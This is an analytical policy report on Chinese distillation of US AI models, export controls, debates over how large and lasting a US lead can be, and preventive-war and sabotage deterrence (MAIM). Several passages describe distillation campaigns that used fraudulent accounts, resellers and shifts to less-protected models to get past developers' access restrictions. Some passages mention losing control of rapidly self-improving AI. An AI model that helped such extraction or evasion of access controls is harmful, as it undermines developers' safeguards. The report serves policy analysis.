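In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of secretly extracting the abilities of its Claude models, which it does not sell in China. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

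Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported far larger numbers. It accused seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five. The counts cover different periods, so the last column converts them to daily averages.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
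| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The number of exchanges may differ from the number of training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build the systems it uses to develop models. But the counts leave out conversations that developers bought from resellers.

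None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report that Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic also accused SenseTime in September.

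The Chinese government has replied more forcefully. PC Gamer reported in April that its embassy in Washington had called a White House memo on distillation "pure slander". On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of systematic extraction. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless, said that developers everywhere use distillation, and threatened countermeasures. The ministry defended the practice more than it denied that the companies had engaged in it.

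Large-scale distillation is very probably real, although Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and outsiders can't check its exact counts. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security, and in September it accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as reported by Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Better evidence comes from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. It found that Chinese organisations are using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

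### How much distillation contributes

The American agencies consider distillation a critical part of China's AI industrial policy, according to CyberScoop. In February, Anthropic wrote that the accused companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. If so, that progress is poor evidence that export controls have failed. That conclusion suits Anthropic, which has long supported the controls. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic has published an estimate of how far behind Chinese models would be without distillation.

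Nathan Lambert, who helped build the American open model Olmo 3 and writes Interconnects, was more sceptical. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he guessed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 150 to 400 billion tokens in all. That would be enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Olmo 3's comparable training set had 20 billion. But he did not think it was "a crucial factor", because turning another model's output into useful training data is itself a research problem, and the output sometimes makes the model trained on it worse.

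Volume is no longer a good reason to dismiss distillation, given the September figures, which came out after Lambert wrote. His method would put Alibaba's exchanges at between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek made more than five times as many exchanges on an average day in July as in the whole campaign reported in February.

His other argument still holds. Developers now rely heavily on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the approaches that worked. Most of the computing goes into the model's own attempts, and another model's answers cannot replace them. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved one mid-sized model's reasoning more than distillation did.

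The history of the gap doesn't show how much copying has helped China catch up. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, puts the gap on Epoch AI's index at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The American agencies say the campaigns had begun by late 2024, when most of that narrowing had probably already happened. But earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and SCSP warns that benchmark scores cannot separate the effects of Chinese research from those of distillation.

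### Whether a copier can overtake

In Gan's model, a follower that only copies never passes the leader. But real followers also do their own training, and a distilled model can outperform the one it learned from. Interconnects gives the example of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which once outperformed the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. Lambert thinks it unlikely, but not impossible, that Chinese developers will pass the American frontier this way.

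Copying from several models can also give a follower a higher average score than any of them. Suppose one American model scores 90 in programming and 60 in mathematics, and another scores 60 and 90. Both average 75. A follower that reaches 90% of the better score in each subject averages 81, though it leads in neither. A planner who sees a Chinese model at the top of a combined ranking should therefore check whether it leads in any single ability. If it does, its developer has probably added something beyond what it copied.

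### Stolen methods and stolen models

Theft can transfer much more than distillation can. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Stolen methods can help the thief build several generations of models, but stolen weights start to go out of date as soon as the leader improves.

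A 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, is the standard reference on how well AI companies protect their weights. Parrack cites it for the view that leading developers are not on track to secure themselves against a state and would probably need help. Parrack still treated this as true in October 2026, and argues that pacing would give the companies time to improve their security. Some companies have kept their strongest models from the public, which makes distillation harder but does little against a hacker or an employee who can access the weights.

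A rival that stole a frontier model would catch up at once, but it would still have to run the model on its own chips. Parrack calculates that, given the nine-to-one American advantage in compute, if China put half its compute into research and an American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for running copies of the model. A single copy may be enough for some purposes, though, such as finding one serious flaw in an enemy's software.

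### Measures against distillation

In February Anthropic took its first countermeasures, which included detecting suspicious patterns of requests, checking customers' identities more strictly and sharing information with other companies. In April the White House promised in its memo to help American developers coordinate. By May the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill against distillation.

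The strongest results so far come from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which reported early evidence in October that new restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99%. According to 许, the company had also closed tens of thousands of accounts and given up "meaningful" revenue by turning distillers away.

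Those percentages are less decisive than they sound. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90%, about 15 million would remain, nearly as many as the three companies made in total in the campaigns reported in February. Anthropic also can't measure collection it doesn't detect. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) says that buying other people's conversations with a model is especially hard to stop.

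Distillers can also move to a less protected model. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber abilities from Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. A developer that tightens access therefore accepts the drawbacks of doing so, while its competitors may get the distillers' business. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described the general trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping a product easy to use.

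There is no sign yet that any of this has lengthened China's lag. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro only 11 days after Anthropic announced its October results, so the new defences can have had little effect on it. Ahmed projects a longer lag but gives no separate figure for distillation. If Chinese developers keep releasing major models about every six months, the first ones trained entirely under the new defences should appear in spring 2027.

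### Why planners disagree about the same gap

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, December 2026) divides China's AI capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The homegrown part includes Chinese talent, data and chips. The derived part includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models for research. The paper argues that a planner considering pacing should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down.

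The invented follower is 30 points and six months behind and gains five points a month. Two planners agree on everything a benchmark can measure today, but one believes that four of those five points come from copying, and the other believes that only one does.

| | Four points from copying | One point from copying |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar lag today | 6 months | 6 months |
| Catch-up time if the leader stops | 12 months | 6.7 months |
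| Catch-up time if the leader stops and all copying ends | 30 months | 7.5 months |
| Calendar lag after a year if the leader continues and all copying ends | 15.6 months | 8.4 months |

A planner who attributes a rival's progress to copying will think a pause safer and countermeasures more valuable. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* reasons this way, saying that blocking both distillation and the evasion of chip controls might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". A planner who attributes the progress to Chinese research would expect much less from blocking distillation, though tighter chip controls would slow that research too.

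ByteDance's progress could help to decide between them. The company, which owns TikTok, reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If the new defences work and copying matters a lot, ByteDance's models should improve faster than those of Alibaba and Moonshot in 2027. The comparison would have to allow for differences in compute, since ByteDance has reportedly trained on restricted chips abroad.

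By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not available to the public. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated networks after four to five months, about as fast as Chinese developers have matched public models. This supports the planner who credits Chinese research, but only slightly, because Moonshot could have learned from other American models. Anthropic also found that distillation can pass on cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about the subject.

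## Policy built on a lasting lead

Anyone who thinks that Chinese developers depend mainly on American chips and American models has reason to think that the United States can stay ahead by withholding both. The argument for trying runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI will give great economic and military power to whoever has it.
2. The leader can stay ahead if it defends its lead.
3. The leader can use its lead to make itself secure.
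4. The leader should therefore make its lead as large as possible.

### Why a state might want to be far ahead

The conclusion fits *offensive realism*, which the political scientist John Mearsheimer set out in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Great powers can all hurt each other, none can be sure what the others intend, and no higher authority will rescue a state that guesses wrong. A state that is strong enough today can't know how strong it will need to be in ten years. Mearsheimer concluded that great powers try to dominate because no lesser position is safe.

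Waltz disagreed. He thought states mainly want security, and that a state that grows too strong frightens others into uniting against it. On that view, a leading state should stop seeking more power once it has enough to be secure.

Realism offers much less support for the claim that the leader can stay ahead. Waltz expected rivals to copy whatever works, and Gilpin expected a dominant state's techniques to spread. Someone who wants primacy for realist reasons therefore needs another reason to think it will last, such as American and allied control of chipmaking. Mearsheimer doubted that any state could dominate the world, because it is hard to conquer a great power across an ocean. He allowed one exception, a state with such nuclear superiority that it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation.

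### From a sliding scale to the largest possible lead

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, brought this reasoning into American chip policy on 16 September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had used a "sliding scale" that aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, and that this no longer suited the times. In technologies on which many others depend, such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The first big chip controls followed three weeks later.

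Suppose the newest American chips are the tenth generation. Under a sliding scale, China can buy the eighth now and the ninth once the eleventh comes out, so the gap stays at two generations. If the limit stays fixed at the eighth, the gap grows with every new American generation unless China improves its own chips. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes the "Sullivan doctrine" as staying several generations ahead, which is closer to the sliding scale Sullivan was replacing.

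Sullivan did not say how large a lead would be enough. He said Russia had resorted to putting dishwasher chips in military equipment, and he cited this as evidence that controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time. But Russia was fighting a war and had no chip industry comparable to China's.

The Trump administration still aimed to win but changed the method. David Sacks wrote in May 2025 that "to win the AI race, the Biden AI diffusion rule must go" (quoted in CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race*, 2025). He objected that the rule kept American technology from spreading around the world. In July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States would sell China only its fourth-best chip, and that the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The H200 decision in December followed the same reasoning.

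This policy was another sliding scale, with the added justification that it would make Chinese companies dependent on the older chips. That works only if they buy the chips and Chinese chipmakers lose business as a result. Beijing was able to prevent this by discouraging the purchases.

In November 2026 the US tightened its policy again with the rule on renting chips abroad. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the bureau belongs to the Commerce Department. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) traces the dispute to differing views of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic and many China hawks expect it to quickly give the leader a decisive advantage. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his allies see it as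 one more step in normal development, and would rather keep China dependent on American chips.

Rhodium Group estimated how each policy would affect the American advantage in compute by 2030. If China's chip production grows slowly, strict enforcement would leave the United States 17 times ahead, and a more transactional policy would leave it 5 times ahead. If production grows quickly, those leads would shrink to 5 times and 3 times. Strict controls therefore add the most to the American lead if China can't build up its own chip industry, and the two sides disagree about whether it can.

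Sullivan has since changed part of his argument. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) writes that American policy wrongly assumed for decades that the country's lead was durable. He now rejects the idea of a finish line and wants the United States to lead in production and military adaptation as well as invention. But he still thinks the country can defend its lead, and he supports chip controls because he thinks relaxing them would give up one of America's most decisive advantages.

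### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, told the Senate in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The company made the full argument in its May 2026 paper *2028*, named after the year by which it expects AI to transform economies and armies.

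In the first scenario, the United States has tightened its controls. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's in 2028, and the lead is growing. Meanwhile, democracies repair weak points in their computer networks and set international norms for AI. Other countries buy American systems and move closer to Washington, which strengthens the lead. Anthropic expects the advantage to deter aggression and to give the United States leverage over Beijing on AI safety and trade.

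In the second scenario, Washington takes no further action or loosens its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Chinese hackers get into more critical infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, good-enough AI, especially in poorer countries.

Anthropic proposes three sets of measures:

- *Chips.* Spend more on stopping smuggling, control the use of foreign data centres, and close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment.
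- *Models.* Make clear in law that large-scale covert distillation is illegal, and help companies and the government share information about it.
- *Exports.* Promote American chips and models abroad, so that Chinese suppliers find fewer customers.

The government has since restricted renting, but as of early December it had not withdrawn its H200 licences.

The second scenario already resembles late 2026, when broad tests put Chinese models four to eight months behind. Anthropic is therefore asking the United States to roughly double or triple its lead, to 12 to 24 months, but the paper doesn't show how it arrived at that range. According to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, Chhabra said in July that the lead was six to nine months and could have been 12 to 18 without distillation, though this was a conference remark rather than a published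 calculation. Anthropic's range is plausible if copying matters a great deal or if tighter chip controls also slow Chinese research.

Even then, Chinese models would match the best 2028 models by 2030. One of Anthropic's main fears is that AI will let the Chinese government automate surveillance and repression, but a government doesn't need the world's best model to watch its own citizens. If a 2028 model is good enough, a two-year American lead delays automated repression in China by two years.

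Anthropic would also benefit commercially from many of these measures, since they would weaken its Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies using the race with China to argue for policies ranging from export controls to lighter regulation. Nvidia, however, would benefit from fewer limits on chip sales, so a planner can't decide whether the controls are justified by asking who profits.

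### Ding's objections

About two weeks after the paper appeared, Jeffrey Ding criticised it in his newsletter, ChinAI, in a post titled *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He mainly objects to Anthropic's claim that a government could field a new military ability "in weeks, not years" after a model acquires it. Ding replies that electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. He also gives a recent example from OpenAI, where three engineers had AI write all the code for a product. Even this small team, with far less to reorganise than an army, had to rearrange its work around supervising the AI, and for a time it spent every Friday cleaning up bad output.

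If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, a one- or two-year lead in models matters much less, and the long-term drawbacks of export controls, such as a Chinese chip industry that Washington can't influence, matter more.

Ding also doubts the suggestion in Anthropic's second scenario that China would win if both countries had equally good models. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China's armed forces are worse than America's at sharing technology, facilities and staff with civilian industry.

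A reader's comment under Ding's article objects that he hardly considers the possibility of enormous improvement in a short time. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed came out months later and strengthens this objection. But better models alone don't make an army retrain faster. Anthropic has a stronger case with cyber operations, which depend mostly on software. It reports that with Claude Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025, so a lead of a few months was long enough for that work.

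The two sides also disagree about safety. Anthropic argues that a close race makes companies and governments less careful. Ding cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which each team knows only its own progress. In that model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous when capability matters little for winning and safer when it matters a lot. This result concerns the number of competitors, not the size of the leader's advantage, so it is weak evidence against Anthropic's claim.

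### How large a lead would have to be

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a bolder argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI could take over AI research by about 2027 and compress years of progress into months. A lead of a year or two might then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which rested on decades of better military technology. He wanted AI companies to guard their secrets much more closely and expected the government to take charge of AI development. The same year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a programme for AI like the Manhattan Project.

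Aschenbrenner was right that AI would soon speed up AI research. But Chinese models are still only months behind, and private companies still build the leading American models and probably still can't stop a determined state from stealing them.

His argument depends on a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as enough superiority "to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that supporters of a race tend to merge several claims: that some possible AI system could give a superpower such an advantage, that the United States can build it soon enough to justify the effort, and that trying is still the best choice once other countries react. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the others.

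Mateusz also argues that being much more powerful is not enough, because the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. These cases are less discouraging for a leader that wants only to disarm a rival, since it would not have to govern that rival. American forces overthrew the Afghan and Iraqi governments within weeks but failed at what came afterwards.

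However, none of those opponents had nuclear weapons, and China does. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads that can reach the leader's cities. A surprise attack that destroys 95% of them leaves 15. If missile defences stop 80% of those, three get through, which could kill millions of people. The leader would have to destroy 99% of the warheads and stop 97% of the rest to have a roughly 90% chance that none gets through. It would also have to trust these figures without having tested the whole system against a real opponent.

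Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent with sensors that find hidden submarines, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and much better defences. Nobody can rule that out, but the leader would have to manufacture and deploy all of it before the follower had AI good enough to devise countermeasures. The leader's factories may therefore limit it more than its AI's intelligence does.

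### Why such a lead is hard to get

Supporters of racing often imagine one level of AI that beats everything below it, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think progress may be more gradual. For example, a country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, while a country at level 29 could still defend itself. If so, the leader has to get far ahead of its rivals to dominate them.

They give several reasons why this would be difficult. If each improvement requires more resources than the last, pushing the frontier forward is harder than following it. A follower can also steal models. They put AI companies' security at level two or three on a common five-level scale, where level five can withstand a top-priority operation by a powerful state. A rival that fears domination might resort to sabotage or an attack. Very rapid self-improvement, the most likely source of a huge lead, also makes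 people more likely to lose control of the AI, and a country that can't control its own AI has no strategic advantage.

They concede that none of this is conclusive. AI may improve companies' security, for instance, or its progress may not slow down.

They also describe the decision to race as a game. In the version that favours racing, a country's payoff is 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. The authors lower the payoff from 2 to 1 if both race, because of the danger of a catastrophe, and from 4 to 3 if a country races alone, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage.

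The payoffs only rank the outcomes. Even with the lower payoffs, a country never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 either way, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Holding back is the better reply to a rival that holds back only if racing alone is worth less than 3. The paper's argument therefore depends heavily on its further claim that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too.

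With a payoff below 3, the game becomes a *stag hunt*, in which two hunters do best by catching a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, who has built technology businesses in China for 35 years, argues that commercial competition in AI is more like a stag hunt than a race, with the United States pursuing superintelligence alone while China gets reliable gains from using ordinary AI widely.

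Graylin's evidence is mixed. Four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, were Chinese in April 2026, which is good evidence of adoption by its users. But he puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, shorter than most broad tests show. He also accepts that in a war, which he considers unlikely, export controls might give the United States time to strengthen its forces and coordinate with allies.

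### From a lead to lasting security

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the leader can use its lead to make itself secure. The evidence is much better that AI confers power and that chip controls can preserve an advantage in compute for some years. But a temporary lead can make the leader secure only if the leader uses it to change something that will still matter after the rival catches up. Graylin notes that the American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years. During that time the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year and built its own bomb. The monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but it did not give the United States control over its rival.

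Slow military approval could use up much of a lead in AI. According to Graylin, approving a model for classified American military work can take more than 12 months, and planners of recent operations against Iran reportedly used a model that was 20 months old. If the United States led China by 12 months and approval took 12 months, American forces would get a new model at about the time China developed an equivalent. The government could shorten the process, but its forces would then rely on less thoroughly tested models.

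Mateusz finds that most supporters of a lasting lead argue for getting there first without explaining what the leader should do with the lead. Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is a partial exception. It proposes that a coalition of democracies gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that support it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a better model would lead to military domination. Drones also require minerals, factories, supply lines and trained units, and China is strong in manufacturing.

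More limited aims are easier to defend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed slowing development to give safety research time to catch up. Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Safety methods developed in that time would still be useful after China caught up, as would software repairs, and neither requires the leader to dominate anyone.

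An agreement with China could also outlast the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to pursue a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Beijing has called his plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the legal scholar Salib (2026) expects China to reject any deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States will need threats to get a mutual deal. A lead could make those threats more credible. But to get China's agreement, the United States would also have to let China come closer to parity, which conflicts with keeping the lead as large as possible.

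## Policy built on a rival that catches up

A planner who expects China to catch up could conclude that the United States should prepare for parity and rely on deterrence to keep the peace. Another planner with the same forecast could conclude that the United States should act while it is still ahead, because it will never be in a better position. They disagree about how much the country would lose by waiting.

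### Why a closing gap can lead to war

Wars destroy things the two sides could have divided between them, so some peaceful bargain should nearly always suit both better. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is the *commitment problem*. A rising state can promise to treat a declining rival well, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is stronger. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power cause this kind of failure in many settings.

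Suppose a leader and a follower are dividing a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight, the winner keeps the whole prize from then on, and each side loses 0.05 per period because of the war. The leader would win with probability 0.9 in the first period but only 0.3 in the second. Fighting in the first period is therefore worth 2 × (0.9 − 0.05), or 1.7, to the leader. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 1 in the first period. In the second, it could expect only 0.3 − 0.05, or 0.25, from a war, so the follower has no reason to offer more than that. Peace is worth at most 1.25 to the leader, so it fights in the first period.

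The follower would give up more to avoid this war, which leaves it with an expected 0.1. If it gave up the whole of the first prize and 0.75 of the second, the leader would get 1.75 and the follower 0.25, so both would do better than by fighting. But the leader has no reason to believe such an offer, because by the second period the follower could get 0.65 by going to war and wouldn't settle for 0.25.

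| Leader's chance of winning now | Chance later | Value of fighting now | Best peaceful offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.25 | War |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.45 | Peace |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.75 | Peace |

The leader's choice also depends on the cost of war. In the first row, the leader would keep the peace if a war cost it more than 0.4 per period. A nuclear war would cost far more. But a cyberattack that ruins a rival's training run might cost less than 0.05, so a government that would never start a war to keep its lead could still be tempted by sabotage.

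Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that strong states in decline start most major wars. In his account, they are most dangerous when they have the better army but the weaker economic base, because they expect the decline to be deep and hard to reverse. One of his main cases is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that Russia would be too strong to fight within a few years. Historians still dispute how much that fear explains. The pattern resembles how some Americans see their country's position in AI, ahead of China in models and chips but behind it in factories and electricity.

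In the example, power shifts by itself. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that a state usually has to build its new strength, and that its rival can threaten to attack if it tries. A credible threat should deter the state from starting a programme that the rival can see. War becomes possible when the rival can't tell whether a programme exists. Their case is Iraq, which the United States invaded in 2003 over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

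Suppose an attack would leave the leader 20 units worse off, and a rival's secret programme, if it succeeded, would leave it 50 units worse off. Attacking is then the better choice whenever the leader thinks the chance of a programme is above 40%. If it attacks when it puts that chance at 50%, and its estimates are accurate, half of its attacks will hit a state that had no such programme.

### The American nuclear lead

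American officials faced this choice after 1945. Even after the Soviet atomic test of 1949, the United States had far more bombs than the Soviet Union for some time, but nobody expected this lead to stay useful forever. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg shows that officials discussed exploiting the lead before it disappeared, and that they did so much more seriously than people later remembered.

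In the early 1950s, several American officials and military planners raised the idea of starting a war with the Soviet Union. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Days later General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if ordered to. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote in a private memo to his secretary of state that if the arms race went on indefinitely, the United States might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the country consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace.

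None of this became policy. The Truman administration disowned Matthews's speech, and the Air Force suspended Anderson. Matthew Ridgway, the head of the Army, objected in 1954 that the study group's idea went against everything the nation stood for. By the end of that year, Eisenhower's official strategy ruled out preventive war.

The reasons were practical as well as moral. A military study of May 1949 estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. Later American arsenals could have done far more damage, but Eisenhower asked his officers what they would do with a victory that left the land from the Elbe to Vladivostok devastated, starving and without a government.

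The shrinking lead still affected policy. In Trachtenberg's account, American leaders avoided confrontation in the winter of 1950–51, when they felt unprepared for a general war, and accepted greater risks in Korea once rearmament had made them stronger. So they had the motive that Fearon's theory describes, but war would have been too destructive for any of them to act on it.

States have been more tempted to take preventive action when it risked little and the target was weak. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor and lost no aircraft. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before China had a bomb and sounded out Moscow about joint action, but China tested one in 1964. Sabotaging an AI project could be less risky than any of these attacks, and the saboteur might be able to deny it. Truman's and Eisenhower's reasons for holding back would then carry less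 weight.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks (head of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (then head of the AI company Scale AI) built a theory of deterrence on this kind of attack. They call it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). Under MAIM, each state warns its rivals that it will disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance through superintelligence, and fear of this discourages such bids.

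The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. They most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people.

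Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* ranks some of a saboteur's many options by severity, from cyberattacks on training runs to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the United States. In between, in ascending order, are covert damage to cables and power connections, assassinations of researchers, and missile strikes on data centres.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think this situation will arise whether or not anyone plans it, and they want to make it safer. They recommend agreeing on a ladder of responses, so that a state would begin with the mildest. They also want rivals to discuss which activities they would not accept, build data centres away from cities, avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a bid, and develop ways to check on each other.

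Either country could have reason to sabotage the other, though most discussion casts China as the saboteur. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt imagine that China has overtaken American laboratories and ask how the United States would respond. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the two countries' choices as a series of games. In these games, both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of striking first makes this problem worse, while adding shared dangers, such as losing control of AI, can make cooperation possible.

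*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a threat of sabotage works only if a state has clearly communicated red lines that it can monitor, the ability to carry out the sabotage, and the will to do it. A red line might be training a model with a certain level of cyber ability. The paper doubts that the will exists, because past sabotage has mostly happened in wartime and destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from present relations.

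### Seeing the danger in time

Critics have concentrated on whether either side could recognise a bid for dominance. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that computing power, chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because progress may come from new algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data. DeepSeek's R1, which owed much to its algorithms, surprised senior officials in two American administrations. A breakthrough might also be made and used before spies could report it. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites. An agent checking on a laboratory also looks much like one stealing from it.

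A government can overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. In Arnold's example, Washington sees China stockpiling chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is preparing a national cloud service. Alternatively, American spies miss a new kind of model until it is too late to respond. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also treats the difficulty of seeing the critical threshold as one of the first limits of the nuclear analogy.

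Two episodes suggest how hard this would be. American agencies drew opposite conclusions from the Soviet pause in missile tests in 1958–59. METR's staff could estimate Anthropic's speed-up only within a wide range, even with the company's help, and a foreign intelligence service would have much worse evidence when deciding whether to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their scheme, and that their transparency measures would help. They are right that suspicion would exist anyway, but a government that has prepared its attacks and announced that it may use them can act on suspicion much faster. Arnold describes how this could escalate, with each side tempted to strike first because it expects the other to mistake its progress for a threat.

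Where to draw the line is a separate problem. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that autonomous AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react once it had begun. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that by most projections the process would take months to years. They add that vague lines can also deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be.

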